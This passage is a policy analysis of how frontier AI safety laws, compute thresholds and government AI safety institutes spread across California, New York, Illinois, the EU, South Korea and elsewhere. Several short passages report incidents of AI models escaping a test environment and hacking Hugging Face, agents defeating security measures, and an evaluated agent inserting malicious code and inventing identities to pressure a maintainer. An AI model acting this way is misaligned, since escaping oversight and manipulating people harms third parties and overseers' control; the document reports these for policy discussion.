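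New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California's became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to S.B. 53, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with S.B. 315.

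Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws. Both legislatures' two-year terms end around the turn of the year, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures. The Act describes these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details for companies that sign it. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could begin fining developers a year later.

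| Law or bill | Status | Main test for coverage | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing at least $100 million | 72 hours | Yearly |
| California S.B. 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; developer's revenue over $500 million | 15 days | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Same as S.B. 53 | 72 hours | Optional |
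| Illinois S.B. 315 | In force from January 2027 | Same as S.B. 53 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill | Same as S.B. 53 | 15 days | Optional |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | Over $5 million of computing on the model and $100 million on all models in a year | Left to the developer | Required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Duties apply | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Required, with exceptions |

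California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), which both describe the enacted law, give it as 72 hours.

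### Clauses that match

CSIS compared nine frameworks: the six state bills in the table, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Under all nine, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses its models for dangerous abilities and takes measures to reduce the risks. These four duties are general enough that several drafters could have written them independently, so they are weaker evidence of copying than the numbers are.

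New York's original bill defined a large developer by how much it spent on computing. The 2026 amendment replaced that with a revenue test of $500 million in the previous calendar year, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical to California's. There is no technical reason to set the threshold at $500 million rather than $300 million or $1 billion, so New York almost certainly took the figure from California's S.B. 53.

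The definition of a catastrophe changed in the same way. Earlier versions of the bills set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's final text, S.B. 53, lowered the death threshold to 50, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then did the same. S.B. 53 also added the risk of humans losing control of a model to the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and the other three states adopted that too. In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic used the same 50-death and $1 billion figures, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

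Where New York and California differ, Illinois often followed New York. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois adopted New York's amended limits and its 72-hour deadline. The Illinois drafters evidently worked from both states' texts.

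### Shutdown duties

No state has enacted S.B. 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omitted it, and that EU legislators had never seriously considered anything similar. An early version of New York's bill would have forbidden developers to release models that posed too great a risk, but the legislature removed that clause. Companies opposed such requirements far more strongly than requirements to publish documents that many of them already wrote.

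A hack in 2026 revived the idea in California. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August the company, which had opposed S.B. 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

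Newsom then returned to parts of the bill he had vetoed. In September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited attempts to make bioweapons with AI, as well as AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived the shutdown duty, or "kill switch". The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They are not yet law, but they include a kill switch, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as steps towards mandatory safety standards.

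Quick copying gave three states a law within a year, but New York and Illinois had passed theirs before the Hugging Face incident exposed this weakness in S.B. 53. If their shared definitions contain the same gap, each legislature will have to close it separately.

### Outside audits

States disagree most about whether an independent organisation should check a developer's work. Legislators added an audit duty to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also began with an audit duty that was later removed. Both final laws, like the Massachusetts bill, let developers decide whether to have an independent audit.

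Illinois kept the audit duty, and from 1 January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish redacted reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require this. Illinois also accepts federal rules as a substitute only if they match its own duties on risk assessment and audits, whereas California and New York accept federal substitutes only for incident reporting, as Wilson Sonsini explains.

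The EU Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

A voluntary version of auditing is spreading too. Virginia and Connecticut recently passed laws on independent verification organisations, which check AI systems for safety risks. In September 2026 California created a similar scheme under S.B. 813, as well as a compulsory register of AI auditors that is due to start in 2029. Neither California law requires developers to have an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but a developer can cite an S.B. 813 audit as relevant evidence if someone later sues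 it over harm from its AI.

### Shared experts, copying and company pressure

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of CSIS argue that the nine frameworks developed together, which they call "coevolution", and reject the idea that the EU exported its model. The timing supports them, since Biden's order came before the EU had settled its rules for frontier models, and EU negotiators used the order's threshold as a benchmark. The American states also chose Biden's figure of 10²⁶ operations over the EU's 10²⁵.

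The same people worked on several of the texts. Bengio campaigned for S.B. 1047 shortly before taking his role on the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. American state legislators coordinated their bills. Many campaign groups, some with the same donors, lobbied in both Europe and the United States, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

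Shared experts are a good explanation for the common list of duties but a weaker one for the identical figures, because people who agree that developers should publish a safety framework need not agree on $500 million or 50 deaths. New York changed its text to match California's after California had acted, which is direct evidence of copying. CSIS itself suggests that the final version of S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting S.B. 53 into practice, also credits that law with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

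New York could not have learned from the results of California's S.B. 53, because Hochul agreed to follow California in December 2025, before the law took effect. Illinois could have observed the law for about six months. It is hard to tell whether these states were copying a larger state or a politically similar one. California has more people than New York, which has more than Illinois, and Democrats controlled all three governments, so the sequence fits both Shipan and Volden's finding that cities follow bigger neighbours and DellaVigna and Kim's finding that states follow others run by the same party.

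States' laws could also match because companies prefer uniform rules. A developer that has prepared a framework for California can reuse it in New York if the laws agree. This would explain why New York moved towards California's lighter law and cut its penalties by 90%. Hochul gave a similar but not identical reason in her memorandum, where she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

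New York kept a deadline one-fifth as long as California's, though, and Illinois added yearly audits, so companies evidently could not insist on uniformity. They seem to have had more success removing the strictest clauses than making the rest identical. Most plausibly, shared experts supplied the list of duties, California's text was the obvious one to copy because it had passed, and lobbying kept the requirements in most copies light. Drafting files and legislators' correspondence would show how much each factor contributed.

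A rule that spreads through experts and lobbyists will reach some countries much sooner than others. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process. An official in a small African or Caribbean state can read S.B. 53 online, but probably does not know the people who wrote it, and frontier developers are unlikely to send a team to discuss amendments.

### South Korea's duty

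Article 32 is the part of South Korea's AI Basic Act aimed at severe harm. It applies to what the Act's enforcement decree calls "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10²⁶ total training operations.

The science ministry's draft safety notice, described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, set out what a developer above the threshold has to do:

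- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle;
- have a system for managing safety incidents;
- submit the results to the government.

The notice combines the threshold with risk-based criteria, so a large amount of computation alone may not trigger the duty. Some systems under the duty will also count as "high-impact" because of how people use them. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that these systems would have to meet both sets of requirements.

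The American laws depend mainly on publication, which lets journalists and researchers compare a company's conduct with its promises. South Korea's duty depends more on the ministry, which must have staff able to judge what developers submit. The ministry can penalise developers only with the Act's low fines. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min criticised the draft decree as too weak, while ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objected that compute thresholds are crude and burden companies.

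*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that South Korean officials called the duty a world first. That is correct for a single country, but the EU's equivalent duties had already applied for five months when the Act took effect in January 2026. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that officials also believed no existing model met the threshold. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, the duty therefore applied at first to something nobody was yet doing.

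The 10²⁶ threshold looks more American than European. The ministry published its draft decree on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed S.B. 53, so it could not have copied the enacted law. It could have taken the number from Biden's order, from S.B. 1047 or from the bills then in progress. It may also have preferred the higher threshold because South Korean developers were less likely to reach it. The American number is fairly good evidence of outside influence, but it doesn't show why the ministry chose it.

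None of the other five national laws compared in the previous section contains a duty based on computation. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway could acquire the EU's duties without drafting their own, because they normally adopt EU single-market law under the European Economic Area agreement. South Korea is also an unusual first adopter because it has a large AI industry and a capable civil service, so its decision is weak evidence of what a country with neither would do.

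### How a copied threshold goes stale

Lawmakers use computation as a proxy for danger because more computation has generally produced more capable models, and because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve. If *C*₀ operations are needed today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the requirement is

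*C* = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

Suppose an ability took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023, and the number required falls by a factor of *g* each year, with *g* set to 3 for illustration. Three years later, the same ability would take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the American and EU thresholds. At that rate, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would keep the ability covered for only about two more years.

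In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of the computation had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes the later stages of training, in which models practise tasks and receive feedback.

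Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold can therefore still cover a developer's largest models while missing others that are nearly as large.

A company with revenue of $5 billion might train one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another with 6 × 10²⁵. The larger model brings the company under S.B. 53, which requires it to publish a safety framework. The smaller one is not a frontier model under that law, so the frontier-model duties do not apply to it, even if the company releases it to far more people. The same is true in New York and Illinois, and the smaller model is also below South Korea's threshold. Only the EU would apply its strictest duties to both models.

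If the company had trained only the smaller model, none of the three American laws would cover it, however dangerous the model was. This could be common. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded from those figures that S.B. 53's thresholds would cover only OpenAI and xAI. Developers rarely publish their totals, so Epoch's list is incomplete and outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that a model falls below the threshold.

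Most of the frameworks allow the threshold to be updated, but each jurisdiction has to make its own updates. South Korea set its threshold by decree, which the government can change without a new act of parliament. Lowering a threshold also draws opposition. Anthropic's draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10²⁵, and the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post).

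#### Designation powers

A designation power lets a regulator bring a particular model under the rules even if it is below the threshold. The EU's AI Office can do this for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with less compute, the Office could act without waiting for legislators to agree on a new threshold.

An early version of S.B. 53 contained a much weaker form of designation. California's attorney general could have reported that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but only a vote of the legislature could have brought them under the law. The final text left out even this. Newsom had vetoed S.B. 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, and then signed S.B. 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. CSIS recommends that American legislators reconsider designation, which would also answer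 his objection to S.B. 1047.

Under designation, companies cannot be sure in advance which models the rules will cover, and a regulator could designate models selectively. The regulator also needs enough evidence about a model to justify designating it, which is hard to get if the developer had no duty to report on that model.

#### Capability tests

Legislators could instead base the duties on what a model can do. For example, a law might apply to any model that can find serious software vulnerabilities without help, however much computation its developer used to train it. The law would still cover a model if a more efficient training method reduced the computation needed.

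In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower score meaning better predictions. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross each one until they can adequately understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text.

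Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage where models learn to solve problems and write code. He also thought developers could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to work harder on reinforcement learning. A law that copied a perplexity limit could therefore become outdated for much the same reason as one that copied the 10²⁶ threshold.

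Tests of specific dangerous abilities avoid that problem, but nobody can run them until training has produced something to test. The July incident at OpenAI involved models that were still undergoing internal tests. A threshold based on planned computation could at least trigger security duties before training starts, and capability tests and designation could determine which smaller models to add later. Somebody would have to run and update those tests, and a small state without its own specialists would have to rely on results from the developer or another government.

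## AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By August 2026 at least nine more governments, counting the EU as one, had set up or announced similar bodies. Legal duties on the developers of these models have spread far more slowly.

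### Who set one up, and when

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the summit, and Japan followed three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three bodies together and concludes that the British process heavily influenced all of them.

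Many of the table's details for Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous online list that should be treated with some caution. It gives South Korea's institute a yearly budget of 10 to 20 million won, which is less than $15,000 for more than 30 staff, so the table omits that figure.

| Government | Date | Form | Known funding |
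|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | New body in the science ministry | £100 million at first |
| United States | November 2023 | Part of NIST, the standards agency | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a public information technology agency | Unclear |
| EU | Early 2024 | AI Office, within the European Commission | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | May 2024 | New role for a research centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year |
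| Canada | November 2024 | New institute linked to the research body CIFAR | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of ETRI, a research institute | No reliable figure |
| France | January 2025 | National institute that involves the state measurement laboratory | Unclear |
| India | Announced January 2025 | In development | 200 million rupees |
| Australia | November 2025 | Early stage | Unclear |
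| Germany | June 2026 | "Virtual" body built on two existing agencies | Unclear |

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Five of the eleven signatories already had an institute or an equivalent. That September, CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* noted that Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea had not yet announced substantial details of their plans. All except Italy have since acted. Italy is missing from the list of institutes in Wählisch (2026), *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

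Kenya is harder to classify. Wählisch includes it in his list, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) mentions it only as the one African member of the institutes' international network, and says the other members each have a dedicated institute. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in China's AI Safety Network, which is made up of research organisations.

### One name, several jobs

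Britain, the United States and Japan gave their institutes technical staff and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers. The institutes' main work is running safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model can, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also test whether users can get around a model's safeguards.

Only the British and American institutes have well-documented arrangements to test models before release. By 2026, the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to its parent ministry, DSIT. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) judges that no other independent body has gained the same access to unreleased models. The American institute had only about a dozen staff in late 2024, but it now has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft,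 OpenAI and xAI.

Japan's institute announced that it would use its partners' evaluations and do no research and development itself. Araujo and colleagues expected Canada and the EU to depend on Britain and the United States too, because both had less money, talent and access to the leading companies. Unlike all the other institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act.

A government that copies another country's AI safety institute can also use some of its tools. Britain's institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it. With Inspect, a small institute can test a model that is already on sale, but it still needs the developer's permission to test one that isn't.

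Such tests also carry risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. According to Wählisch, the institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself, but a new office with fewer specialists might not have noticed it.

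### Why governments copied it

Governments copied the British institute for reasons other than its results. Japan created its institute in February 2024, and Britain did not publish its account of testing advanced models until that May. As late as October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only Britain had published significant work on specific evaluations.

Summits fit the timing of the announcements better. Britain and South Korea each announced an institute at a summit they hosted, and France created one days before the Paris summit of February 2025. India announced its institute about a year before hosting the 2026 summit. A host has an interest in looking as serious as its guests, and creating an institute for that reason would be emulation. But a government that already wanted an institute might have treated the summit as a deadline or saved the announcement for it.

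Contacts between experts probably explain why the institutes resemble each other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. But the formal agreements came too late to explain the first decisions to create institutes. Britain and the United States signed their agreement in April 2024, when both institutes already existed, and Britain's partnership with Canada followed Canada's funding announcement.

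Some governments may have wanted early access to models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that official status helped institutes negotiate, since a company that refused might later be forced to give access. This reasoning fits Britain and the United States but not Japan, which planned to rely on other countries' tests. In Germany, the hope of access affected the institute's design. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that interest groups wanted the institute kept separate from the regulators so that developers would trust it.

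Developers encouraged the trend. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to give the American institute a basis in law. In their letter, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) quotes, they pointed out that other nations were establishing institutes and linked the American one to US leadership. They were arguing from competition, though to support an institute that already existed.

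Germany shows how a common shock can combine with copying. It signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but did not decide to create an institute until 8 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Wählisch writes that the idea gained wider attention during a debate about Mythos and cyberattacks on the financial system. Pralle and colleagues write that the decision carried out the Seoul commitment and was inspired by the British institute. As with the cloning bans, the shock probably affected the timing of the decision more than its content.

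None of these accounts mentions a threat or a penalty, and Italy's failure to follow up its signature has had no visible cost.

### "Safety" becomes "security"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this formally completed a shift from broad AI safety towards national security, and that it put civil society's concerns outside the institute's scope. Later that year the Trump administration, which was turning against AI regulation generally, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

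Testing continued after both changes. According to CSIS, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for its institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The narrower mandates may still have changed which risks the institutes study, and a list of testing agreements would not show that.

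Not all other governments followed Britain's name change. Canada and Singapore still had "Safety" in their institutes' names in 2026. France called its body the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, but it chose that name shortly before Britain's change. Germany's institute is initially split between the cybersecurity agency, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. A second phase is due to widen the institute's work, and its permanent legal form and location are undecided.

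### Losing access for 17 days

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic appeared to comply and had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. One reason an American official gave for the policy was "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

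The administration then reversed its position, The Straits Times reported on 12 October 2026 in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain has one of the best-funded institutes, a close alliance with Washington and three years of work with the developers. An institute in a smaller or less friendly state would have less to offer in return for access, and could lose it for longer.

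Even with access, an institute that finds a serious danger can't necessarily make the company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. Wählisch adds that criticising a developer too forcefully could threaten future cooperation. Developers can mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found.

### The international network

The United States launched a network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but are not separate members. In September 2024 the United States announced Kenya as the final member at that stage. The members first met in San Francisco that November. CSIS expected them to save money by dividing up research, and to agree on how to test models so that one country's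 results would be meaningful in another.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network removed "safety" from its name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the new name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain became the network's coordinator. The United States stayed in the network, and NIST (2026) said in a statement that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions.

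The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document at about the same time. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. Smaller institutes contributed papers on method. Singapore's discussed how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, while France's advised evaluators with few resources to begin with quick, light tests. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents. It still listed the same ten members, without Germany or India, although Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that it intends to take part.

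*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordination "increasingly nominal", citing American withdrawal from joint testing. That is too harsh a description of the work on methods. But countries need much less trust to agree on how to run a test than to share an unreleased model, and closer cooperation may happen between pairs of countries. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership, which covers information on frontier risks and, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

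### An office is easier to copy than a duty

South Korea has both opened an institute and passed a binding law, which allows a comparison within one country. It announced its institute in May 2024 and opened it about six months later. Its AI Basic Act took effect only in January 2026, with fines suspended at first. The Act covers far more than frontier models, which explains some of the gap, but the comparison still fairly illustrates how much more a government has to settle to regulate companies than to open an institute.

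A government can often create an office by assigning staff and a budget. The American institute had $10 million, Singapore gave a new task to an existing centre, and Germany started with staff from two agencies. Araujo and colleagues note that the first institutes also avoided much political difficulty because they had no regulatory powers. No company had to change a product, and several of the largest companies lobbied for the institutes. A government could announce an institute at a summit and decide later what it would do. Germany is still deciding what its institute will do.

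Because institutes are easy to set up, their number is a poor guide to how soon legal duties will follow. Of the network's seven members outside the EU and the United States, only South Korea appears to have a frontier safety duty in force. Britain has had an institute for three years without passing such a duty. An institute could, however, later supply the specialists a regulator needs.

The institutes have also spread mainly among rich countries and large economies. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a shared institute for Africa, which would let countries pool specialists that few of them could employ alone.

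## European delays and American pressure against AI rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that smaller states have copied most. Meanwhile the United States was using tariffs and trade deals to discourage digital rules abroad, and its federal government was trying to stop American states from regulating AI. Governments can copy a delay as easily as a law, and a stronger country can press them to delay. So far there is good evidence that American pressure reduced digital taxes, but most known delays to AI bills have domestic explanations.

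### The EU's postponement

The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk duties would have started only once the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidance were available. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would then have had six months to comply, and AI built into regulated products would have had twelve. The proposal also set final dates in case the standards never came.

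EU governments and the European Parliament rejected the conditional start and set fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The table shows the dates in the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

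| Part of the AI Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

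Legislators gave companies certainty by delaying the rules for high-risk systems until the latest dates in the Commission's proposal.

Some products will be exempt from the duties for even longer. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years.

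### What took effect in August 2026

The duties for the most capable models went ahead on schedule. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks and fine them (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks that developers of these models must address. Enforcement of the Act's bans began the same day, as did the duties to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

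The July regulation also made parts of the Act stricter. After a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, it added the ban on sexual deepfakes, which the Commission had not proposed. It also detailed how the AI Office can inspect companies and make their promises binding.

The EU therefore delayed its rules on everyday uses of AI, which are the ones smaller states have mostly copied, but kept its safety duties for frontier models. A state that copied the high-risk duties in 2024 or 2025 could have to enforce them before the EU does, without the European standards that were supposed to explain them.

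### Why the EU delayed

The regulation's official explanation is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had made the same point in November 2025, saying that companies needed the standards a year before the duties began (Euronews, 2025).

EU politicians also wanted to help European companies compete. When governments approved the text in June, a Cypriot minister said in the Council's press release that it was a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the original proposal as partly an attempt to head off criticism from large technology companies.

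American pressure may have contributed. A senior EU official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act, according to The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure* (2025). Officials feared the White House might retaliate over trade or cut off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. A Commission spokesman, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025), acknowledged complaints from industry and member states but said the matter was not for a third country to decide.

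The missing technical standards explain better than American pressure why the EU delayed the duties for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models. Most of the leading developers of general-purpose models are American, so those duties would have been an obvious target if Washington had dictated the changes. The missing standards don't explain everything in the package, though. The Commission also proposed to drop companies' duty to make their staff literate in AI, which needed no technical standard, and Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version.

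### American trade pressure

In February 2025 the White House issued a memorandum on foreign digital rules that affect American companies. That August, President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* argues that the administration could not undo the EU's rules and so tried to stop other countries from copying them.

Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia made nearly identical promises in trade agreements with the United States. They agreed not to impose digital taxes that discriminate against American companies, or other measures that discriminate against American digital services. None of the six agreements had taken effect when CSIS examined them. By spring 2026 the United States had also signed trade agreements with Bangladesh, Ecuador and Taiwan, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's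 *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026).

Under their new trade deals with the United States, Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would jeopardise essential American interests. Argentina, El Salvador and Ecuador accepted no such duty, as *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) shows. Only Malaysia's agreement states that the country may regulate in the public interest.

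These agreements don't define discrimination, so they could affect AI safety provisions. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) suggests that duties based on thresholds might count as discriminatory. A safety duty that begins at 10²⁶ operations would fall mainly on American developers, so Washington could call it discriminatory even if the law treated a Chinese developer the same way.

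#### Effects on digital rules

Giardini used a database of digital policy to compare the eight months before the February memorandum with the eight months after it. Developments in direct digital taxation fell by more than half, and new restrictions on moving data across borders fell by about a quarter. He does not claim that American pressure caused these falls. Late entries to the database could make the second period look quieter than it was, but they are unlikely to explain so large a drop in tax developments, because total entries fell by only 4%.

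Individual cases suggest a link between American pressure and countries dropping digital taxes and duties. Canada rescinded its 3% digital services tax in June 2025 to continue trade talks with the United States. Pakistan suspended a similar 5% tax on foreign companies in July. Indonesia had prepared to charge customs duties on software and other digital goods, but promised in its deal with the United States to undo those preparations.

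Giardini found that American pressure had much less effect on AI rules. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with the United States that include passages on "pro-innovation" AI policy, but these do not require them to repeal anything. His clearest domestic example is Britain, which reportedly delayed its AI law to align with Washington.

CSIS finds that small economies accepted the clauses in return for tariff relief, while Brazil, South Korea and the EU resisted more. Small states are therefore the most exposed to this pressure. But most of the six signatories had little digital regulation to give up, so the clauses' larger effect may be to discourage officials from proposing new rules.

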